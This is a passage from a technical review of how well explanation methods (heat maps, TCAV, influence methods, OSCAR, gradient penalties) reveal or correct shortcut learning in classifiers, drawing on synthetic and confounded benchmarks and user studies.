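Five other methods also marked the null block: integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and occlusion. LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. Occlusion hides one patch at a time and records how the output changes. Its marks on the null block are harder to explain by hypothetical digits, because it only hides what is already there. Shah and colleagues compared the maps from these five methods by eye, so it is unclear how large the problem is for them.

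### A feature that only cancels noise

BlockMNIST networks have no use for the null pattern. Some features, however, say nothing about the label and still help a model to predict it. Statisticians call them *suppressor variables*. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives an example with two features:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η,

where z is the label, +1 or −1, and η is noise unrelated to it. On its own, x₂ is pure noise. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so the best rule subtracts x₂ and is always right.

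Suppose η is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A model that uses only the sign of x₁ is right 84% of the time, and the model that subtracts x₂ is right 100% of the time. If the evaluator redraws x₂ from another example, the subtracting model's score becomes z + η − η′ and its accuracy falls to 76%. This drop shows that the model's output depends on x₂. Judged by the model's behaviour, an explanation therefore scores a hit if it marks x₂ and a miss if it doesn't.

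*cc-Shapley* (2026) relates suppression to the statistical problem of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, and knowing its value makes the causes informative about each other. Here the label and the noise both affect x₁. If x₁ is 1.5, an x₂ of 0.5 means the label is +1, and an x₂ of 2.5 means it is −1. Without x₁, x₂ gives no information about the label.

A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative feature. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear rule weights them in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses variances of 0.8 and 0.5 in its example. With a correlation of 0.8, these give x₂ a weight about 1% larger in magnitude than that of x₁. Gradient-based methods and LRP reproduce this imbalance, because their scores for a linear model reduce to its weights.

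Researchers disagree about whether marking x₂ is an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important if it is statistically dependent on the target. By this definition x₂ is unimportant, and most popular methods produce false positives. The practical argument for the definition is that people read explanations to find out what is related to the label, and current methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounded feature. The two call for different responses, because relying on a shortcut is a weakness, while relying on a suppressor often improves a model. Someone who mistook x₂ for a shortcut and removed it from the model above would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 84%.

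A definition based on the data doesn't show which features a particular model uses. Suppose the label depends on whether two coin tosses match. Neither toss alone predicts the label, so a measure that takes features one at a time would rate both as irrelevant, although every accurate model must use them. *cc-Shapley* acknowledges this weakness in such measures. But in a confounded training set, the definition is too lenient. Both halves of an MNIST-CIFAR image depend on the label, so an explanation that marks the photograph doesn't count as wrong under the definition, even if the network uses only the digit.

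Although a shortcut benchmark must take its ground truth from the model, a developer still needs to know about the data, because the two facts together determine what to do:

| | Predicts the label on its own | Does not predict the label on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on it** | An intended feature or a shortcut | A suppressor, or one part of a combination |
| **Model ignores it** | The photograph, for most MNIST-CIFAR networks | The null pattern in BlockMNIST |

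Marks on features in the bottom row are false alarms. Marks in the top right cell are correct but easy to misread. A simple statistical test of the feature against the label is enough to distinguish them from marks in the top left cell.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) judges explanations against the data rather than the model, and extends the test to images and non-linear problems. Its labels depend on small shapes made of four squares, placed on one of three backgrounds: independent noise, correlated noise or photographs from ImageNet. With correlated noise, but not independent noise, the pixels around a shape carry information about the noise inside it, so a model can use them as suppressors. The benchmark covers 16 explanation methods and three types of model. One score is the share of importance that falls on the shapes, and another measures how far the importance would have to move to match them.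 Simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the model, did better than some explanation methods.

The benchmark defines the background as unimportant, so a method that scores low on correlated noise may have marked pixels the model ignores, or it may have correctly marked a suppressor, meaning background pixels the model uses to cancel noise. The comparison with edge filters is stronger evidence against the methods, because a developer could produce the edge-filter maps without training a model.

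*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method meant to remove suppressors from explanations. It takes a local linear explanation, such as one from LIME, and converts its weights into a description of how the features vary with the model's output. For a linear model, each feature's covariance with the output can provide this description. In the example above, the output x₁ − x₂ varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so the mark on x₂ disappears. After an extensive search over settings, PatternLocal produced fewer marks outside the shapes in XAI-TRIS than the other methods.

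On confounded data, the covariance step can mark features the model ignores. In ordinary MNIST-CIFAR images, the digit and the vehicle always agree, so the type of vehicle varies with the output of a network that uses only the digit. Covariance alone would therefore mark the photograph. Computing covariance on a decorrelated test set would avoid this, but a developer who could build that set would already know about the shortcut.

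### Watermarks that light up regardless

In 2019, researchers reported that LRP had highlighted a photographer's watermark in a classifier's pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class, and the case became a standard example of an explanation exposing a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it.

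They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appears on half of each. The third version has no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The scores below give the percentage chance that a network ranks a random dog and a random cat in the right order:

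| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced images | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded images used the watermark as a shortcut, and those trained on balanced images did not. Clark and colleagues then explained all the networks on the same test images, with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means that the two averages are equal. They tested integrated gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation.

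The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced dataset. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, while the training dataset explained only 2% or 3%. On watermarked images, the ratios for the two groups of networks were hard to tell apart by eye, except with one variant of LRP. An edge filter applied to the raw image gave similar results.

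The comparison between confounded and balanced training is strong evidence because the two groups of networks differ greatly in how they use the watermark, yet the explanations hardly reflect this difference. A balanced network may still use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, so some importance there could be correct. That would not explain why using the watermark as a shortcut adds so little to its importance.

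The watermark's ratios were highest for the networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues take this as further evidence that importance doesn't follow what a network has learned. But the bottom row of the table shows that watermarks did affect these networks. Their score fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on balanced images and to 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs, as if the watermark made a dog look more like a cat. Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may therefore correctly reflect how an unfamiliar object disturbs a network.

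Clark and colleagues suggest that the methods respond mainly to *salience*, meaning brightness and sharp contrast. To test this, they reversed the pixel coding so that bright areas had low numbers and dark areas had high ones. This kept the information in the pictures the same, and networks trained on them performed just as well. But with Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for networks whose training pictures included watermarks. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still gave the watermark extra importance.

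The reversal for integrated gradients occurs because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, measured from a baseline. The methods that did better with black backgrounds in SMERF also multiply by pixel values. Yang and Kim had already criticised this practice after seeing explanations highlight the dog that their model ignored.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were brighter. Networks trained on it scored 96.8 on similar images and 64.3 when lightness no longer depended on the class, so they relied on it heavily. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance each explanation method gave to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter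 images and less in darker ones, whether or not the network used it as a cue. Only Deconvolution gave the correct result, with extra importance for lightness in both dark and bright images when the network relied on it and no such change when it didn't.

These results don't cover every explanation method. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and default settings, and they did not test Grad-CAM or plain gradients, the two methods that gave the fewest false alarms on BAM. The results still undermine the original watermark story. A highlighted watermark is evidence of a shortcut only if the same method doesn't highlight it on a comparable network that ignores the watermark.

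### Useless features that still change the output

Many synthetic benchmarks do not measure which features the model relies on. The designer makes the background useless for predicting the label and assumes that an accurate model will ignore it. In their benchmark for class attribution maps, Domeniconi and colleagues draw filled or empty circles, squares and triangles over crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same distribution of backgrounds for all six classes. They conclude from the networks' accuracy of about 99% that the shape drives the classification, and they count any importance assigned to the background as an error.

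High accuracy on new backgrounds shows only that the background rarely changes the answer, and several results above suggest that useless features often affect the score. In BAM, the object doesn't predict the scene, yet removing it raises the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%. Watermarks had no predictive value for networks trained without them, but still lowered those networks' scores. With suppressors, the most accurate model uses the uninformative feature.

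Another problem arises if the reference map covers only a shape's drawn outline. An empty circle differs from a filled one because the background shows through the middle. Painting over the middle would turn the empty circle into a filled one, and an accurate network should then change its answer. An explanation that marks the middle would therefore lose points for marking something the network depends on.

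The evaluator could easily check this assumption by swapping the backgrounds outside the shapes and recording how much the score changes. Shah and colleagues did a version of this when they blanked the null block, but they report only that the predictions stayed the same.

The assumption may also have affected Domeniconi and colleagues' conclusions. They used the dataset to compare automatic scores for explanations by how closely each one tracked how well a heat map matched the shape. A new score of their own came first. They then repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset where the reference comes partly from removing parts of a bird and measuring the change in the model's output. There, the new score did no better than ROAD, an existing score computed by removing pixels in order of importance and tracking the model's confidence.

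## Whether a person can discover an unknown shortcut from explanations

An evaluator who computes the swatch's attribution share in Decoy MNIST already knows that the swatch exists and which corner it is in. A developer looking at heat maps of a new model usually does not know whether there is a shortcut or where it would appear. Confirming a suspected shortcut means checking a known region, such as the corner of an X-ray where a hospital's tag appears, while discovering one means noticing something that nobody has identified among everything else the explanations highlight.

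Most toy benchmarks test whether explanations can confirm a known shortcut, because the designer plants the shortcut and scores explanations on the block that contains it. Yet researchers often cite the results as evidence that explanations help people discover shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) object in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that the reported successes mostly involve shortcuts researchers already knew or suspected, and that people in user studies have struggled to find unexpected ones.

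They also describe what a developer must do to catch a hospital tag with each type of explanation. With a heat map, the developer must pick an image that has the tag and explain the class that goes with it. With TCAV, the developer must think to test "hospital tag" as a concept and collect images of it. With an influence method, the developer must choose a tagged test image and notice that the top-ranked training images also have tags. These steps are easy for someone who suspects the tag, but anyone else has to come across a tagged image by luck or see something odd in the explanations of untagged images.

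### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo and colleagues altered three real datasets to test both tasks. One has about 12,000 training X-rays of children's hands in five stages of development, another has about 5,800 training X-rays of knees in five grades of arthritis, and the third has photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal to the training images of a single class, either a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blur over the background. In one case, they put the tag "MGH" on the hands in the pre-puberty class, as if those X-rays all came from one hospital. They call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible, although a careful viewer might notice the blur.

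They then checked which models relied on the signal. They took images without the signal that a model had assigned to another class, added the signal, and counted how often the answer switched to the class that had the signal in training. They counted a model as confounded if more than 85% of the answers switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every signal and every class. This is a good check because the altered images are conflict cases, but it leaves out models that rely on a signal moderately. It also tests only the answer, so a signal may still have affected a clean model's score.

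To compare heat maps, they used a standard measure of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made four comparisons:

- The *known signal* measure compares a confounded model's map of an image that contains the signal with a mask that marks only the signal. A high value means that the map would confirm a suspicion.
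- The *cause for concern* measure compares confounded and clean models' maps of an image without the signal. A high value means that someone who sees only such images would have no warning.
- The *false alarm* measure compares confounded and clean models' maps of an image with the signal. A high value means that the map would raise the same suspicion about both models.
- A variant of the false alarm measure compares a clean model's map of an image with the signal with the mask itself.

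The results for hand X-rays were as follows:

| Comparison | Tag, input gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, input gradients | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the mask | 0.56 | 0.61 | | |

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave much the same results as input gradients. The heat maps confirmed the tag fairly well, and the results for stripes were similar, but all four methods did badly on the blur. A table in the appendix seems to make the same comparison for blur but gives 0.70 for input gradients, which is hard to reconcile with 0.21.

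The false alarms are the more serious problem. Maps from clean models also resembled the mask of the tag, although the tag almost never changed these models' answers. On the dog photographs, input gradients matched the mask slightly better for clean models (0.76) than for confounded ones (0.71). Even a developer who knew where the tag was would therefore have learned almost nothing from the match about whether the model relied on it.

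The evidence about unknown signals is harder to interpret. For input gradients, the cause for concern measure was 0.37, which is weak similarity by the rule of thumb, so the maps of confounded and clean models differed considerably even on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The score alone doesn't establish this, but they may be right. Two clean models with different random starting weights might also produce maps that differ this much, and a person who noticed a difference still wouldn't know from it what is wrong. Comparing pairs of clean models would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

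TCAV was less prone to false alarms. It detected the confounded models when the researchers included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the concept scores of confounded and clean models were statistically indistinguishable.

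Influence methods have a different problem. For confounded models, they ranked training images containing the signal higher when the test image also contained it. Those images all belong to one class, so the top-ranked images become more uniform, and a developer who checks whether they match the test image's class will trust the confounded model more.

Software can also propose the concepts. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and tests each group of similar segments as a concept, so nobody has to think of the tag beforehand. But in the tagged images, the segmentation isolated the tag only 25% of the time, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

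### Telling confounded and clean models apart

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. They first tested the known signal measure on artificial heat maps, where pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect maps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a similarity below 0.001 for two random images. The measure probably depends heavily on details such as how the maps are scaled, so the rule of thumb may not hold across studies.

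Their alternative is to train a classifier to look at an explanation and say whether it came from a confounded or a clean model. Its accuracy on explanations from new models is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% means that the classifier found no useful information. The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of explanations from each group, the lowest possible average loss, in bits, is

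1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of explanations. D is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Because real classifiers rarely reach this minimum, Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. The same scale applies to heat maps, concepts and influential examples, which the earlier measures could not compare.

The researchers used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in one class. For each artefact, they trained 100 confounded and 100 clean models. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models in each group, and they tested it on the remaining 30. Heat maps from integrated gradients scored between 72% and 83% on dSprites and almost 100% on 3dshapes. Influential examples scored between 68% and 89% across the two collections, and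 extracted concepts scored between 57% and 74%.

The most surprising scores came from images that had no artefact and belonged to a class that never had one in training. Perfect artificial heat maps scored only 49% on these images, which have nothing to mark, but real heat maps from 3dshapes scored at least 98%. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these real maps.

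These results show that training on a shortcut changes the explanations throughout the dataset, but not that the explanations point to the shortcut. If confounded models merely produced slightly grainier maps, the classifier could reach 100% without any map marking the square. The two groups of models also learned from different images, so the classifier may partly detect that difference rather than reliance on the artefact.

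A developer with one model of unknown quality could not use this method as it stands, because the classifier needs explanations from many models, all trained with the same artefact and already labelled as confounded or clean. The shortcut is "unknown" only in the sense that the classifier is not given its location. Anyone who can produce these models knows the artefact and could add it to some images to see whether the answers change.

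A single clean model would be of limited use for comparison because heat maps can differ even between two clean models. To recognise a meaningful difference, the developer would need several models with the shortcut and several without it. Training a clean model also requires data without the shortcut, which is difficult to arrange before anyone knows what the shortcut is. Data from another hospital might lack the tag, but the patients and scanners would differ too. The method would come closer to discovering unknown shortcuts if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could recognise models that rely on some other artefact. Cardozo and colleagues did not test this, because they trained and tested on one artefact at a time.

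### What people conclude from explanations

A classifier can use patterns that people can't see, so researchers need to test separately whether explanations are useful to people. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some of the models had defects. In one condition, the researchers had replaced the backgrounds of the training photographs so that the model could identify the breed from the scene, such as snow or a canyon.

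The researchers confirmed that this kind of training teaches a network the shortcut, using related networks that told birds from dogs. In the training images, every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. When tested on backgrounds without animals, one network gave the class that matched the background 97% of the time.

With input gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the confounded model and 4 for a normal one. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants who judged the confounded model said the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. These results are fairly encouraging, although some participants still recommended the confounded model. A background fills much of the picture, however, so it's easier to notice in a heat map than a small tag. Every group saw heat maps, so the ratings don't show how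 much the maps helped.

For the other defects, such as wrong training labels, participants relied mainly on the model's predictions and rejected models that were visibly wrong. That strategy fails for shortcuts, because a confounded model gives the right answers as long as the shortcut feature correlates with the correct label.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants and added a group that saw only predictions. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The median ratings on the same scale were:

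| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Confounded model, no warning | Confounded model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, and that only TCAV led people who were warned to reject the confounded model. The ratings are a little more favourable to SmoothGrad and TCAV. Without a warning, people who saw either of these explanations gave the confounded model a 3, while people without explanations gave it a 4, and neither explanation lowered the rating of the clean model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided. Influential examples seem only to have made people more cautious, since both models got a 3.

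Ratings are also an indirect measure of discovery, because someone can distrust a model without knowing what is wrong with it, or find the shortcut and recommend the model anyway. In pilot studies reported in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked people which features the model used.

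Photographs are awkward for this purpose because people bring their own ideas of what a model should look for, and a dog pasted into a bamboo forest makes them suspect the background immediately. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) avoids both problems with computer-drawn images of two invented animals, each made of eight blocks. One animal has a pair of limbs moved inwards along its spine, and the other has the pair moved outwards. The designer can separately vary the colour of the animal and the background, the roundness of the blocks and the pose, and can link any of these to the type of animal. Some limb positions are ambiguous, so a model can classify those images more accurately by using the linked features.

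In a first test with 30 people, Schuessler and colleagues linked colour and rotation to the type of animal. Participants saw example images sorted by the model's score, without any other explanation, and judged a list of statements about what the model used. Of the 30, 83% correctly confirmed that it used limb position, 43% that it used colour and 47% that it used rotation, so the planted shortcuts were neither obvious nor impossible to find. However, agreeing with a listed statement that the model uses colour is easier than thinking of colour unprompted, so even this test falls between confirmation and discovery.

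Sixt and colleagues used the sorted images as a baseline in a study with 240 people. The baseline group saw 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. A second group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network, each illustrated by images with the relevant regions highlighted. A third saw counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the model's output. The network was invertible, so its internal features z could be converted back into an image. Its score was w·z + b, so adding αw to the features changes the score by exactly α‖w‖², and inverting the result produces an image with the new score.

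People who saw the concepts did worse than people who saw the sorted images. People who saw counterfactuals did about as well as those who saw the sorted images overall, and better for some features. Even the five concepts that the researchers selected correlated only weakly with the model's score, at between 0.21 and 0.34. The study omitted heat maps, which would not easily have distinguished colour from roundness here because both occupy the same pixels.

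Ordinary MNIST-CIFAR images would look much the same when sorted, whichever half the network used, so the success of sorted images doesn't mean that they show what a network relies on.

Sixt and colleagues established their ground truth by changing one feature at a time, and the results did not divide the features cleanly into relevant and irrelevant. Changing the colour reversed the model's prediction for 7.1% of images, changing the roundness did so for 3.9%, and bending the animal, which had no connection to its type, did so for 3.6%. Turning the animal changed the score slightly more than changing the roundness did, so a participant who said the model was sensitive to rotation would have been partly right. The planted features, colour and roundness, differed from the others mainly because they changed the score in a consistent direction. A straight-line fit explained 75% of the variation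 in score changes for colour and 31% for roundness, but almost none for bending or turning.

### Finding an example that shows the shortcut

In Iris-Cancer and MNIST-CIFAR, the shortcut is present in every example. In real data, it may affect only a few examples, and a person has to see one of them to discover it. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, argue that most evaluations skip this search by showing people only examples that contain the shortcut. They describe what a fair user study would need but did not run one.

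They ask designers of confounded text to meet two conditions. The shortcut must be *adoptable*, meaning simple and predictive enough for a model to learn, and the text must remain *natural*. One dataset of film reviews fails the second condition because it inserts the word "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones. This makes the sentences ungrammatical, and a reader can spot the inserted words without seeing an explanation.

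Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie", so the word always indicated a positive review. They left the remaining sentences unchanged. They trained a BERT model on this data and tested it on sentences containing "movie" from the original test set. Its accuracy was 47.5%, no better than guessing, so it had learned the shortcut.

Integrated gradients highlighted "movie" in sentences that contained it, but fewer than 3.3% of sentences did. Even at 3.3%, someone reading explanations of randomly chosen sentences would have about an even chance of seeing the word in the first 20, and would need to read 69 for a 90% chance. One highlighted "movie" in a film review is unlikely to stand out, so the reader would probably need to see several. A method that marks the shortcut perfectly may therefore be little help in discovering it unless the reader has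 some way to choose examples. Idahl and colleagues suggest grouping similar explanations and showing people a summary of each group.

### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Some shortcuts would remain hidden even if the reader looked at the right image. For instance, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features they use. If sex predicts the diagnosis in the training data, a network may use those features to make the diagnosis. A clinician who looked at a heat map marking them would see what appeared to be ordinary tissue.

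OSCAR, a method from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replaces visual inspection with a statistical comparison of three models. To test whether a diagnostic model uses the patient's sex, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Train a second diagnostic model on data in which sex doesn't predict the diagnosis, and a third model to predict sex from the same images.
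2. Make a heat map from each model for every test image. Divide the maps into the same regions, such as squares of a grid, and rank the regions by their average importance.
3. For each model, take each region's median rank over all test images.
4. Fit the ranks from the model under test to those from the balanced model with a straight line, and keep what is left over. Do the same for the ranks from the sex predictor.
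5. Compute the correlation between the two sets of leftovers.

A strong positive correlation means the model under test gives the regions that best predict sex more importance than the diagnosis explains. The regions that contribute most to the correlation show where the shortcut may be.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the faces and chest X-rays, they built confounded training sets of 10,000 images with only 50 conflict cases. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. With more conflict cases in the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces, so it varied with the strength of the shortcut. Probe results did not vary in the same way, and one chest X-ray network encoded sex about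 as clearly when trained on balanced data as when trained on confounded data.

The regions also seem to affect the model's behaviour, at least for faces. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspect regions on one network and increased that of the regions linked to hair colour. Accuracy on the group the network classified worst rose from 21% to 75%, but stayed at 21% on average when they used shuffled versions of the region map instead. The same adjustment barely helped one chest X-ray network and slightly harmed another.

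OSCAR calculates its reported p-values by shuffling the regions, which treats them as independent. But the heat maps came from Grad-CAM, whose coarse cells can each cover several regions, so the ranks of neighbouring regions are partly dependent. This would make a weak correlation look more significant than it is, though it matters less for correlations above 0.9.

OSCAR doesn't need a mask of the shortcut, but it needs a label for the suspected attribute on every training image, enough data to balance that attribute against the diagnosis, two additional models, and images aligned well enough that each region corresponds across images. The developer must therefore already suspect the labelled attribute, such as sex. OSCAR can then confirm the suspicion and locate the information about that attribute in the image, but it can't discover an attribute that nobody has recorded. It is also insensitive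 to rare shortcuts because it takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. An image cue as uncommon as the word "movie" in the film reviews would hardly change any region's median. Achara and colleagues leave shortcuts confined to a small part of the data for future work.

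## Whether changing the explanation changes the model

Once a developer knows about a shortcut, they can use explanations to retrain the model as well as to inspect it. If an explanation describes what a model uses, then training the model to have a different explanation should change what it uses. For example, a developer who sees heat maps marking the swatch in Decoy MNIST could retrain the network with a penalty for every mark on the swatch. The network might then learn to recognize the digits, or it might keep using the swatch while its heat maps no longer mark it. A confounded dataset can distinguish these outcomes because accuracy on the decorrelated test set depends on the features the network uses, not on how its explanations look.

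### The explanation penalty

Ross and colleagues built Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST for this experiment. Alongside the data, they supply a mask A with one entry for each input dimension d of each example n. The entry is 1 if the dimension should be irrelevant for that example and 0 otherwise. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

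- The first term, "right answers", is the ordinary cross-entropy. Here yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k.
- The second term, "right reasons", squares the input gradient in every marked dimension. Unmarked dimensions add nothing to it.
- The third term penalises large parameters θᵢ, which keeps the network's function smooth.

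The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant features but doesn't reward gradients on relevant ones. Even a relevant feature can correctly have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. The mask can differ between examples, so it can cover the swatch in whichever corner it appears.

Ross and colleagues use the log-probabilities summed over all classes because this worked best in practice. This choice also prevents larger weights from shrinking the penalty. The gradient of a probability shrinks as the network becomes confident, so multiplying all the weights by ten would reduce a penalty on that gradient to almost nothing for most examples, without changing any predicted class. With two classes and a score w·x, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2p)w, where p is the probability of one class. Its size approaches that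 of w as the network becomes confident, so larger weights increase the penalty.

The strength λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers normally pick the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if that data has the same confound, this would favour a network that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference, while a much stronger penalty outweighed the labels and reduced accuracy to chance.

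On Iris-Cancer, they marked the four flower columns in every row. Over 350 random splits, the resulting networks had almost the same test accuracy with and without the flowers, whereas ordinary networks lost 11 points when the flowers were removed. On Decoy MNIST, marking the swatches raised accuracy on images with random swatches from 55% to the same architecture's accuracy on standard MNIST. The second result is stronger evidence because most of those images are conflict cases, so a network that still followed the swatch on a noticeable share of them would have scored lower.

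On Toy Color, the network always learned the corner rule with ordinary training. Penalising the corners made it use the top-row rule instead. This took masks for about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. The network used a mixture of both rules across a wide range of intermediate penalty strengths and mask counts. A developer who penalised a shortcut too weakly could get such a mixture and still see perfect accuracy on ordinary test images.

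Ross and colleagues measured the mixture by the share of large gradients that fell on the corners and on the top row. The penalty acts on these same gradients, so the measurement isn't independent of the training.

A mask also gives the network information that the labels don't contain. When Ross and colleagues penalised every Toy Color pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Some of the benefit of an explanation penalty therefore comes from what the person who drew the mask already knew.

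### Searching for other models without a mask

Ross and colleagues also propose a way to find alternative models when nobody knows the shortcut:

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradient for every training example, and mark each dimension whose gradient is at least 0.67 times the largest one for that example.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked dimensions.
4. Add the dimensions that the new network relies on most, judged by its gradients, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

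On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and poor accuracy, as expected, because the dataset contains only two rules. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the Iris features, and later ones had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the standard one, although by the last round some explanations had begun to highlight the swatches again.

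Yunis's procedure, described earlier, follows the same plan but blocks directions in the network's weights instead of input dimensions. Both procedures produce a series of models without identifying the intended one. If the first network uses the intended feature, the second will be pushed towards the shortcut, so the developer needs an expert or some conflict cases to choose between them. The search also depends on accurate gradients, because a shortcut that they miss never enters the mask.

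### A flat gradient and a working shortcut

The main objection to these methods is that a network can learn to look right while still using the shortcut. An input gradient describes what happens very close to one input, and the penalty applies only at training examples. Suppose a shortcut b is −1 in one class and +1 in the other, and the network computes

s(b) = 2[ReLU(b + ½) − ReLU(b − ½)] − 1.

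This score is −1 when b = −1 and +1 when b = +1, so it classifies every training example by the shortcut. But it rises only between −½ and ½, where there are no examples, so the gradient penalty is exactly zero. The same thing could happen on Decoy MNIST, because its training swatches come in ten separate shades and the penalty doesn't constrain the score between them.

Ross and colleagues' networks evidently did not do this, and the third term of the loss may be the reason. The score above needs larger weights than the straight line s = b because it climbs twice as steeply in the middle. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that gradient penalties work only with strong smoothing of this kind. They prove a version of the claim for a statistical method that fits smooth curves to data. Even when the curve's slope along an irrelevant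 feature is zero at every training point, the prediction can change with that feature, and keeping the change small requires a very smooth curve.

They show the same effect in a small network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. Without a weight penalty, the decision boundary ran in the right direction near each training point but curved between them. A strong weight penalty straightened it. But smoothing applies to every feature, so it also makes the intended feature harder to learn.

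A comparison on images shows why the size of a gradient can be misleading. Heo and colleagues used their own version of Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image is a digit and the other half is a colour that identifies the class, with the two halves in random order. At test time, the colour belongs to another class. They trained one network with the gradient penalty and another with a perturbation method described below. The median gradient on the colour half was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with the perturbation method, which makes the gradient penalty look almost 3,000 times better. Relative to the gradient on the digit half, the figures were 0.26 and 0.05, which makes it look about five times worse, because the penalty had made the network less sensitive to the digit as well as the colour. The two networks had similar test accuracies, at 72.5% and 68.1%.

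### Perturbing the shortcut instead

Heo and colleagues propose changing the marked features during training and requiring the network to keep the right answer:

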